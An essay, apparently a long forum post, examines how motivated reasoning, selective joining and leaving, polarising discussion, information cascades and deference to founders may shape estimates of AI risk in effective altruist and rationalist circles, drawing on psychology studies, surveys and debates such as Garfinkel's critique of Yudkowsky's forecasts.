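Effective altruists and rationalists put a lot of trust in quantitative skill, and a well-known experiment suggested that such skill can make bias worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what they meant. For some participants, the study was about a new skin cream. Suppose that 200 people who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 people who did not use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 71% of the users got better, compared with 83% of the others. Many readers still conclude that the cream works, because 200 is more than 80, or more than 100. The researchers chose their numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

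Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with changes in crime instead of rashes. People who had scored well on a numeracy test did much better than others on the skin cream version. On the gun ban version, answers divided along political lines, most widely among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that these people used their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suited their politics.

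Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), using a large sample and an analysis plan registered in advance, and did not find that more numerate people are more biased. Other evidence is mixed. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, some researchers find that open-minded thinking and scientific skill reduce motivated reasoning, others find that able people use their ability to defend what they already think, and recent work on several personality traits finds no difference. The popular claim that intelligence makes motivated reasoning worse is therefore doubtful. But ability may not prevent it either, since the experienced debaters were still overconfident in whichever side they drew.

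### When prior beliefs look like bias

In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand set out a more basic objection to experiments like the one on gun control. People who want different things to be true usually already believe different things, and different starting beliefs can produce the same pattern of answers without any bias.

Suppose that one in five drug trials is so badly run that its result is no better than a coin toss, and that the rest always give the right answer. One doctor is 90% sure that a certain drug works. Another gives it only a 10% chance. A new trial finds that it works. By the rules of probability, the chance that the trial was badly run is now

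0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12% for the first doctor, and

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 56% for the second.

The 0.1 is the chance that the trial is badly run and happens to favour the drug. Both doctors started out thinking there was a 20% chance that the trial was bad, and neither cares what the answer is. Yet an observer who saw one doctor accept the trial and the other criticise it might accuse both of bias. The AI safety researcher who scrutinised the reassuring paper may have the same defence, if she had good reasons for her earlier beliefs.

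This defence has a limit. The sceptical doctor should still raise her estimate of the chance that the drug works from 10% to 50%, because the trial might well be sound. If she finds a fault and stays at 10%, her prior beliefs do not justify this unless the fault is serious enough to make the trial worthless. How far people change their estimates after a series of unwelcome results is therefore more revealing than whether they criticise those results.

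Some experimenters have tried to measure wishes and beliefs separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people both whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy, some of them without knowing its results. Both wishes and prior beliefs affected the ratings. But people may have held the beliefs because of the wishes, or the other way round. The debating study largely avoids this problem, since chance decided who argued for what. It is good evidence that having a side to defend can change beliefs, but we cannot tell from it how much of any real dispute comes from that.

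### Why believe something frightening?

If people tend to believe what they would like to be true, widespread fear of human extinction seems odd. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research on people who avoid tests for serious diseases, a behavior that economists explain as a kind of self-deception that keeps anxiety down. Kunda describes a 1960 experiment in which people who became convinced that certain events were likely began to see those events as more desirable, presumably because they wanted to look forward to a pleasant future.

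Money can encourage reassuring beliefs too. Some financial advisers invest their own savings in the poorly performing funds they earn commissions for selling. Around the financial crisis of 2007–8, people who worked in sales for mortgage providers did worse with their own property investments than people with no expertise. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest such people had come to believe their own sales pitches. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company has a similar incentive to believe its products are safe.

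People can benefit from believing in a catastrophe without wanting it to happen. The belief can give them a sense of purpose, as it did for Mike Blume. People who spot a danger that others have missed also gain status, at least among those who agree with them. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, specialists' years of training would lose their value, and their funders would have less reason to continue.

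The wish to belong may matter even more. Kahan and colleagues point out that one citizen's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but people can lose trust, reputation and even work if they hold an opinion their friends dislike. Each person then has a good reason to agree with their friends, although everyone would be better off if people followed the evidence. The same is true of a programmer whose flatmates, friends and colleagues all work on AI safety. Her estimate of the risk has almost no effect on the risk itself, but it may affect her friendships. This happens with only a few questions. Americans do not divide into camps over whether antibiotics work, for example, because nobody treats the answer as a sign of loyalty.

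These motives do not all push people towards the highest estimate of danger. People who want their work to matter have reason to believe that the danger is serious but preventable, since their work would be pointless if doom were certain or if there were no danger. They have at least as much reason to exaggerate how much they are helping as to exaggerate the threat. The wish to be useful therefore does little to explain why some people conclude that humanity has almost no chance. Those people may want the approval of friends who admire bleak honesty, but a theory that can supply a motive for every possible estimate is a weak explanation of any of them.

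The balance of motives also changes over time. A student who has just heard about AI risk gets only worry and perhaps some teasing from believing in it. After ten years in the field, the same person might have to give up a career and a circle of friends to abandon the belief. Comfort therefore probably influences the general public more than professionals, who are probably influenced more by purpose and belonging. This is an inference from research on patients, salespeople and voters, not people who worry about AI.

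### Zhang's case against his own movement

*The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (Zhang, 2021) argued that the movement is badly exposed to motivated reasoning. Zhang, who worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, thought groups are most at risk when they have ideological reasons to prefer an answer before they investigate, when results seldom correct them, and when they have little contact with respected outsiders who disagree. He believed effective altruism met all three conditions, though he admitted he had left out points in its favour, such as its habit of vigorous public debate.

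His most vivid example comes from a consultant with no connection to the movement. In the 1990s, a company developing a medical device paid the consultant to estimate the device's cost-effectiveness. The company applied no pressure, and the consultant felt objective. About ten years later, the consultant reread the work and saw that nearly every choice slightly favoured the device. Reviewers had not noticed because each estimate was reasonable on its own. Multiplying ten estimates that are each 10% too high gives a result about 2.6 times what it should be.

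Zhang reasoned that if effective altruists often do the same, people who check their work should mostly find errors in the organisation's favour, and more careful analysis should usually make its work look less effective. He gave several examples that fit. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had taken credit for changes in people's careers. When Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked some of these people more detailed questions, some described a significantly smaller role for it. In a 2015 estimate of its own impact, Giving What We Can discounted future donations by 3.5% a year. According to Zhang, organisations in the movement were then acting as if the right figure was between 10% and 20%. A promise of $100 in ten years is worth $71 today at a rate of 3.5%, but $39 at 10%.

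Other examples came from work on animals and the climate. A 2018 critique of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, found errors that mostly made the charities look better. Effective altruists quickly embraced Giving Green, a new adviser on climate donations, although a critic who examined some of its original recommendations agreed with none of them.

For work on catastrophes, Zhang found hardly any published calculations to check. One exception came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. An outside reviewer's estimate of its impact was lower but still large, and the reviewer remarked that the group was not unusually bad but "uniquely transparent". Organisations that publish no figures escape this kind of criticism. Zhang thought that relying on good judgement instead of calculations would not help, since it is even easier to mislead people, or oneself,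 without numbers.

One reader admitted to eating more animal products after becoming convinced that only consequences matter morally, on the theory that giving them up would use energy needed for more important work. The reader said that nearly every rough calculation of this kind produced the convenient answer, and feared that longtermists do the same when they justify a favourite project by saying that it *might* improve the far future. Someone else objected that this justification fails even by longtermist standards, because a longtermist still has to ask which project improves the future most. That is correct, but people who already have the answer they want may not ask that question.

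Zhang asked whether his examples were what one would expect to see if motivated reasoning were common, which is not the same as showing that it is common. When a commenter objected that he had picked the examples himself, he agreed. He concluded that there was "strong evidence of nonzero motivated reasoning" and some chance that the problem was widespread, but that he could not say more.

Zhang also acknowledged that, because of the optimizer's curse, even an honest organisation will usually have overestimated the projects it chose. That makes it harder to treat such overestimates as a sign of motivated reasoning, as he had proposed. One reader suggested distinguishing honest organisations from biased ones by whether their later reviews move towards the truth or towards the answer they want.

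Readers also offered counterexamples. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, decided that its early teaching had achieved little and dropped much of it. Someone at Open Philanthropy wrote that whenever he examined a proposed AI project from a longtermist point of view, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good, so he mostly funded research and training. These examples are as hand-picked as Zhang's. Zhang thought that a proper study would take a representative sample of the movement's assessments and check them for signs of bias.

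A year later, Zhang relayed and accepted the criticism that a small number of central people make most of the movement's important decisions, and that his examples had hardly covered them. He replied that it is hard to criticise reasoning that people keep private, or projects they never start.

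## Who joins, who leaves and how discussion shifts opinion

A movement can become more alarmed even if none of its members reasons badly or changes their mind. Suppose five equal blocs in a group put the risk of a catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%. Their average is about 25%. If the two least worried blocs lose interest and leave, the average rises to 40% and the median rises from 10% to 30%. Someone who saw only the two averages might think the group had found new evidence of danger.

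The people at 10% used to hold the middle position, but they are now the most sceptical members left. If they get tired of being the sceptics and leave too, the average rises to 55%.

### Evaporative cooling

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares this process to a way physicists cool a cloud of trapped atoms. They let the fastest atoms escape, and because these carry away more energy than average, the remaining atoms are colder on average. Similarly, the first people to leave a movement after a disappointment are probably those who already had doubts and had been restraining the others. One reader pointed out that the metaphor is reversed, since the movement loses its coolest members and heats up. The political scientist Russell Hardin had described the mechanism earlier, without the name.

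Some cults seemed to grow more fanatical after a prophecy failed, though later researchers have disputed this. The usual explanation was that believers who had given away their property could not bear to have been wrong. Yudkowsky suggested that a group can become more fanatical on average even if no individual does, because the doubters leave. He added that those who stay may then become more extreme themselves because they hear fewer objections.

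Yudkowsky's evidence was a handful of stories. When followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many left with Branden, and the institute that now carries Rand's name is "reportedly" more fanatical than the original circle. On a mailing list that Yudkowsky belonged to, a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them quit, and the list moved to the left. The second story fits his theory well. In the first, he assumed that the people who left were the moderates because they left, but some of them may simply have liked Branden better.

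Members who put the risk at 80% might leave before the doubters do, because everyone else seems complacent to them. If the two most worried blocs in the example left, the average estimate would fall to about 5%.

Yudkowsky concluded that groups should be slow to expel dissenters, because after each expulsion the next most unusual member becomes the odd one out. But a group that reopens its founding question at every meeting will not get much done, and Yudkowsky also saw some truth in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes real progress only after its members stop trying to make their work accessible to outsiders.

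### People who hear the whole argument

Joining distorts a group's average estimate at least as much as leaving does. Suppose the same five blocs make up the general public, and people's chance of joining a campaign is proportional to their estimate of the risk, so someone at 80% is eighty times as likely to join as someone at 1%. The public's average is still 25%, but the campaign's is 59%.

The effect is harder to notice when the case for a belief is long. Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a five-step argument, and at each step a fifth of those still listening find it unconvincing and leave. About 328 people stay to the end, and all of them believe the conclusion. They can truthfully say that everyone who stayed to the end accepts the argument. If a sceptic objects to any step, they can also say that four out of five people who considered that step found it convincing. Yet about two-thirds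 of the original audience rejected the argument, and most of them never heard the later steps.

The numbers would look the same if the argument were sound and every sceptic had made a mistake. Many people also give up on advanced mathematics, and their leaving is not evidence against the theorems. But agreement among those who stayed is much weaker evidence than they think. A fairer test would pay randomly chosen people to hear the whole argument and the best replies to it.

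### Who effective altruists are

The latest large survey of effective altruists, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Forlini reports that 68.8% were men and 26.3% were women, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. Politically, 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right and 7.3% called themselves libertarians. Among those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. A quarter of respondents were vegan. Since nobody has a full list of effective altruists, the researchers could not check how well the sample represents them, and they suspected that less involved people were less likely to answer.

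Critics of the movement often cite these figures, and people with similar backgrounds may well share blind spots. But Ballan reports that demographic differences had only small effects on which causes respondents favoured, while engagement with effective altruism was by far the strongest predictor. Highly engaged respondents would give 39% of resources to longtermist causes and 30% to helping people in the near term, compared with 35% and 37% for the whole sample. A movement could therefore recruit much more varied members and still end up with a core that agrees about AI.

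Engagement might make people more concerned about AI, perhaps because they learn more about it. People who are already concerned might also get more involved, or people who disagree might become less involved and answer fewer surveys. Neither a single survey nor a series of surveys that reach different people each time can separate these explanations. When climate change overtook AI as a top priority in the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities acknowledged that the cause could be uneven sampling, longtime members changing their minds or a change in membership.

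Following the same people over time helps distinguish those who changed their views from those who left. The share of respondents who described themselves as left-wing, as opposed to centre-left, fell between 2022 and 2024, and one reader of the results suspected that scandals had driven leftists out. The researchers then looked at people they could identify in both surveys. Of the 228 who had called themselves left-wing in 2022, 61 now called themselves centre-left. Left-wing respondents were only slightly more likely than centrists to be missing from the second survey (77% against 74%), so there was little sign of an exodus. But with about three-quarters of the first sample missing, the researchers could not tell who had left the movement and who had just skipped the survey. Comparing the same people's views on AI over time would give a better idea of how much of the rise in concern comes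 from persuasion.

### Discussion among people who agree

A group's views can shift even when its membership stays the same. After like-minded people talk to each other, they tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists call this *group polarisation*, though the group need not split into camps.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, put 63 Colorado citizens into ten small groups, each drawn from either Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, spending about fifteen minutes on each and trying to agree on an answer. Participants gave their own opinions anonymously before and after. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions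 within each group became more alike, while the participants from the two cities moved further apart. The experiment was small, and because members of a group influence one another, it provides much less evidence than testing 63 people separately would.

Polarisation can happen even if everyone handles the evidence correctly. Suppose five people would each put a risk at 10%, or odds of one to nine, if they knew nothing special about it. Each has come across a different reason to worry, and each reason is good enough to double the odds. They therefore arrive at the meeting with odds of two to nine, or 18%. After sharing their reasons, all five have odds of

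1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 9,

which is a probability of 78%. Nobody has said anything false or given a reason too much weight. But suppose five other people, who saw no point in coming, each knew a reason for calm that would halve the odds. Anyone who heard all ten reasons would be back at 10%. The people at the meeting should have allowed for what the absent people might have told them, which is difficult to do without knowing what it was.

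Shared information only partly explains why groups become more extreme. This shift has also occurred in experiments where members exchanged hardly any information, so people must also respond to what others think, whether because they want approval or because they copy someone they admire.

### Deliberative polls

Other ways of organising a discussion give different results. In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers invite a random sample of the public and randomly assign them to small groups. Participants read balanced briefing materials, hold moderated discussions and question a panel of experts. They do not have to agree on anything, and organisers discourage shows of hands. Each person fills in a private questionnaire before and after.

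*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examined 21 of these events, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 cases. The group's average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45.4% of them. The typical shift in a group's average was 0.022 towards the middle, on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual opinions moved much more, by about a fifth of the scale on average. Members' opinions became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but usually only slightly.

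Individual events can produce much larger changes. Colorado Politics (2026) describes one at which Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Many of the Republicans had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes, but learned in the discussions that they pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Fishkin is the source of this account and one of the four people who analysed the 21 polls, so he has an interest in the method's success. However, the measurements in the larger study are detailed, and the effects he and his colleagues were looking for would have been easy to see.

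Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado experiment in several ways, so it is hard to know which differences matter. Luskin and colleagues think that mixed groups, good information and the absence of pressure to agree all help, but say there is little systematic evidence about each feature separately. Hearing the other side is probably not enough. Schwardmann and colleagues studied debaters who heard the other side for an hour and kept most of their bias, but these debaters also had a side to defend.

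A weekend retreat on AI risk is closer to the Colorado experiment than to a deliberative poll. The guests have chosen to come, many have read the same essays, and some will have to agree afterwards on what to fund. The organisers could commission a balanced briefing, but people who disagree about AI often also disagree about which objections deserve space in it.

### What AI experts know and what they fear

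Surveys of experts might seem to avoid these problems, because experts work in many places and don't all know each other. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research and whether they agreed with nine statements about the risk.

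Only 21% of respondents knew a fair amount or more about "instrumental convergence", the idea about power-seeking AI that Thorstad criticises, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The people who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

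Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This is possible, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the first article silly are unlikely to read more. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, nearly all of whom will know the terms and be concerned about the risk. Their presence alone would produce some correlation, even if learning the terms changed nobody's mind. The correlation is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

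A sceptic could use the same survey to argue the opposite, but that argument would have the same weakness as Field's. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning, so the sceptic could infer that people who understand how these systems work may be less afraid of them.

In one part of the study, Field tested whether information changes minds by giving each participant one of four short readings, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but by too little to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the readings might have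 had a larger effect. But a reading that takes under five minutes can't replace months of study, and only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per reading.

Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% replied, which is normal for surveys of this kind but leaves a lot of room for selection bias. Suppose half of the people he contacted thought AI researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, and 15% of them replied, compared with 5% of the others. The overall response rate would be 10%, and 75% of the replies would come from people who held that view. In the actual survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Nobody knows whether people with this view were three times as likely to reply, but Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more willing to take part.

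Respondents were also less alarmed than the 77% figure suggests. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI "are generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger deserves attention and also think that the people who talk about it most are exaggerating.

### Asking the leaders of AI safety

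In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked guests to estimate the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of them expected that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

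As the organisers pointed out, these are the opinions of people who have already decided that the danger is worth a career. Someone who gives AI a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, or who thinks such systems are a century away, is unlikely to run an AI safety organisation, so the selection affects the estimates of both risk and dates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, the middle half of the estimates for when machines would be able to do all human jobs ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. In the summit survey, the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036. The questions differed, and AI had advanced a lot in between, but such a wide gap probably also has a good deal to do with whom the organisers asked.

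One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and had then presented the poll as the view of "leaders and key thinkers". The memos had argued for more work on the danger that a small group might use AI to seize power, and 73% of respondents wanted more resources for that work. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another reader listed several circles that did not fit the summit's main outlook, including academics in machine learning and campaigners for a pause in AI development. One attendee thought that about half of these circles were decently represented.

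An organiser replied that a meeting about existential risk will attract people who worry about it, and that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos. The organisers promoted some memos at first but soon ranked them by the guests' votes, and some of the promoted ones did poorly. The guests also disagreed about the risk, with estimates ranging from 5% to 95%. On average, they slightly favoured spending less on preventing a takeover by AI systems themselves, the danger for which the field is best known. That result came mostly from guests who expected advanced AI later.

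## Deference to founders and prominent thinkers

Nobody can check every claim behind an estimate of AI risk, because the question draws on computer science, economics, military strategy and the philosophy of mind. It is therefore sensible for a newcomer to defer to someone who has studied the subject for twenty years, but if many members defer to the same person, the group can become less accurate.

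### Eleven voters and a founder

If eleven people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92% of the time, because six of them are seldom wrong at once. Now suppose one of them is the group's founder and five others copy the founder's answer. Those six votes are a majority, so the group is right only when the founder is, or 70% of the time. If only three people copy the founder and the rest vote independently, the figure is about 80%.

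The same thing can happen when the founder does know more. Suppose a group of eleven decides by majority vote, and the founder is right 75% of the time while the other ten are each right 65% of the time. If everyone votes independently, the group is right 87% of the time. Anyone who copies the founder becomes more accurate, but once five people do, they and the founder form a majority, and the group is right only 75% of the time.

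This changes if the other members know nothing. If they are right half the time, and the founder is right 70% of the time, an independent vote gets the right answer only 55% of the time, so they should all copy the founder. Whether to defer to a founder therefore depends partly on how much everyone else knows. Members of real groups are also never fully independent, since people who have read the same books tend to make the same mistakes.

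### How a cascade starts

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that sensible people who decide one after another can end up ignoring their own information, even if none of them is a leader. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

Suppose people take turns saying whether a new technology is dangerous. They all start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. Each has privately seen one piece of evidence, which points to the truth 70% of the time. They announce their verdicts but not their evidence, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own piece.

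Ann's evidence suggests danger, so she says "dangerous". Ben's does too, and he agrees. Carla's evidence suggests that the technology is safe, but she can tell from the two verdicts that Ann and Ben both saw signs of danger. For her, the odds of danger are

7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3,

or 70%, so she says "dangerous" as well. Dev, who comes next, realises that Carla would have said this whatever she had seen. He learns nothing from her, which leaves him in the position she was in, and everyone after him is in it too. A hundred people may then agree on the strength of two pieces of evidence.

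Ann and Ben will both be wrong 9% of the time and both be right 49% of the time. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two people start again. The cascade will therefore be wrong 9/58 of the time, or about 16%, however many people join it. That is better than one person's 30% error rate. But a vote of eleven people judging independently would be wrong only 8% of the time, and a vote of a hundred almost never.

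Cascades are unreliable and easy to break because they rest on little evidence. If someone published one more piece of evidence for safety, the next person whose own evidence suggested safety would find the evidence evenly balanced and say "safe".

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory by asking people to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant saw a private draw from the urn, guessed publicly in turn, and was paid if the guess was right. In some rounds the early guesses agreed, and later participants had the best chance of being right if they followed those guesses, whatever they had drawn themselves. In most of those rounds they did follow, and a cascade formed.

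The participants in the urn experiment knew that everyone had seen the same kind of evidence. Readers of an online forum usually don't know how much a stranger has studied, or whether the stranger is also copying someone. But people on forums often explain their reasons, which makes a cascade less likely. The risk is greatest when they exchange only numbers, because "I'd say 30%" without reasons tells readers about as much as a participant's guess about the urn.

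### Who is at the centre

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the effect of communication on a group's accuracy depends on who listens to whom. Communication made the group's estimates more accurate in decentralised networks and less accurate in centralised ones. The researchers randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group, and then to a position within the network. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* By contrast, the classic theory, as Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017) summarises it, is that crowds are wise only as long as their members don't talk to each other.

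A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a meal contains 100 calories and four people guess 95, 100, 105 and 200, for an average of 125. If the person who guessed 200 is unsure and moves halfway towards the others' average, while the others stay put, the group's average improves to about 113. But if that person is at the centre and the others each move halfway towards 200, the average rises to about 163. If the person who guessed 100 is at the centre instead, and the others move halfway towards 100, the average falls to about 113.

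A central figure can therefore help or harm a group, and researchers disagree about how much the shape of the network matters by itself. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, a review by Centola (2022), called centralisation "the key network property" behind the wisdom of crowds. But *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed four experimental datasets covering 4,002 people and concluded that looking at the network alone is not enough.

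Unlike people whom an experimenter puts at the centre at random, founders may have got there by being right about something important before anyone else, or by being unusually confident.

### Denial that spreads from the top

In a cascade, people cannot see each other's evidence. People can also have all the evidence and refuse to accept it. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled a group whose members receive the same news about a joint project. They enjoy looking forward to success and hate dreading failure, so they are tempted to explain bad news away, even though they may then keep working on something they ought to abandon. Each member eventually receives

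θ × [αe + (1 − α)ē].

Here θ is how valuable the project turns out to be, e is 1 if the member carries on and 0 if they stop, and ē is the average of everyone else's choices. A small α means a member's outcome depends mostly on other people.

If the project has become harmful, θ is negative and colleagues who carry on make things worse. Suppose each of your nine colleagues who keeps selling a dangerous product will eventually cost you $10,000. If they all carry on, accepting the bad news means expecting to lose $90,000 that you cannot save, whereas if they all stop, you expect no loss from what they do. Their denial therefore gives you more reason to look away, which in turn makes the truth harder for them to bear. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If the project is merely disappointing, with θ low but positive, your colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm benefits you. That makes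 bad news easier to accept, so denial tends to limit itself.

Let q be the probability of good news, and let H and L be the project's value after good and bad news. The same group can settle into either realism or denial if

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L),

provided its members care about hope to the right degree. The left side reflects the ordinary appeal of believing good news, and the right side reflects the damage that other people's delusions do. With H = 10, L = −5 and q = 80%, the left side is 3. If α is 0.1, the right side is 4.5, so either outcome is possible. If α is 0.5, the right side is only 2.5, and the members' preferences settle the outcome. Closed groups whose members share a common fate are therefore the most exposed.

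Leaders matter because a deluded boss may put an employee out of work, while one overly hopeful employee does the boss little harm. Under some conditions, the boss's temperament alone determines whether the boss is realistic or in denial, and the employees follow. Bénabou cited the energy company Enron, whose staff held an average of 58% of their pension savings in its shares. Most never sold, though they could have at nearly any point before it collapsed. But this evidence comes from case studies and official inquiries, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market.

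The model is about wishful thinking, so it applies most naturally to companies that build AI and want to believe it is safe. Bénabou mentions in a footnote that some people hate disappointment so much that they would rather expect the worst. One could adapt the model to a group of such people, but he thought this "defensive pessimism" less relevant in practice. It seems a weak explanation for why anyone would follow a leader into believing that nearly everyone will die.

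The model fits these groups better when the bad news is about their own work. A researcher can be gloomy about AI and still deny that her institute's programme is failing. Her colleagues' denial gives her little extra reason to join in if the programme only wastes a little money. But if it is speeding up the technology she fears, the truth is much worse for her and denial could spread, especially if the director already denies the problem.

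### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

The movement's best-known argument about deference concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky. On April Fools' Day 2022, he published a LessWrong post about "death with dignity", in which he described humanity's chances of surviving AI as very poor. He was serious, and he urged readers to do whatever would most improve the odds, but some took the post for a joke and others thought he was telling them to give up.

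Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought the post had frightened people more than it should have. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is clever and has spent a long time on AI risk. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-middle single digits, and thought the risk might deserve more attention than any other existential risk. But he worried that excessive estimates would distort the movement's priorities, make its members anxious and damage its reputation.

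Garfinkel's clearest examples came from Yudkowsky's youth. By 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to arrive "no later than 2010" and to cause human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understood it, this was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and its original plan was to build a superintelligent AI before anyone misused nanotechnology. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his small team could succeed by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also promoted Flare, a new programming language that was supposed to solve problems no other language realistically could. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who followed the project at the time, recalled that hardly any work went into Flare.

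Garfinkel also discussed a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power building "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then rewrite its own code and rapidly transform the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data. Progress since then had used huge amounts of both, and Garfinkel thought this favoured Hanson on this point. He added that Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project that now looked like a dead end.

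Garfinkel's next two examples concerned the strength of Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky recalled that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. In Garfinkel's view, the case for doom still had serious gaps at that time and depended on AI improving very suddenly. Yudkowsky had also relied on "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had objected that this theorem and the assumption that an AI is intelligent are not enough to show that it would have dangerous goals. Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken this record into account.

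These examples are not equally strong. The predicted dates for nanotechnology and for the institute's own AI passed without either arriving. The others count as mistakes only if Garfinkel was right about questions that were still in dispute. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he still expected sudden progress, thought the early arguments for AI risk were sound and put the chance of doom above 50%. He added that it made no sense to criticise Yudkowsky for not admitting errors that Yudkowsky didn't think he had made. Shah wrote that the coherence argument had a better version, which Yudkowsky might have meant, and Garfinkel later said he might drop that example.

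### What hand-picked mistakes can show

Garfinkel labelled his own examples "cherry-picked", and explained in the comments how he chose them. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had decided that Yudkowsky's record was worse than people thought. After the "death with dignity" post, he planned to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. He then realised that he had used the examples that came to mind, and that a longer search would probably turn up better predictions. He did not want to spend the time on a full count, so he dropped the claim that the examples were typical. He also conceded that he had not done enough to defend his conclusion about how much people should defer.

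One reader compared the post to hiring an investigator to list every bad thing that a widely admired woman had done. Whether the list should lower your opinion of her depends on how long a list you expected. Suppose a critic searches 25 years of a bold writer's work for bad predictions and finds six. If such a search would turn up six for 90% of good forecasters and for all bad ones, a reader who initially thought the writer equally likely to be good or bad at forecasting should think there is a 53% chance that the writer is bad at it. If the critic had instead picked ten predictions at random and found six wrong, and good forecasters are wrong 20% of the time and bad ones 60%, the same reader should be 98% sure that the writer is a bad forecaster.

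Habryka thought the oldest examples worthless. He compared them to a school essay and listed foolish things he had believed as a teenager, including that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Yudkowsky had also repeatedly disowned his early views. Another reader answered that disowning a prediction does not remove it from one's record. Garfinkel added that few people decide around the age of 20 that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, and then help found an organisation to deal with it. The early belief also closely resembled Yudkowsky's view in 2022.

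Garfinkel has the stronger argument here, though the example is only one forecast, made more than twenty years earlier. What Yudkowsky learned from the forecast matters more than how old he was when he made it. He had written a series of essays about his youthful errors, but Garfinkel thought they dealt mostly with why Yudkowsky had taken so long to fear AI, and hardly at all with why he had been so confident about dates.

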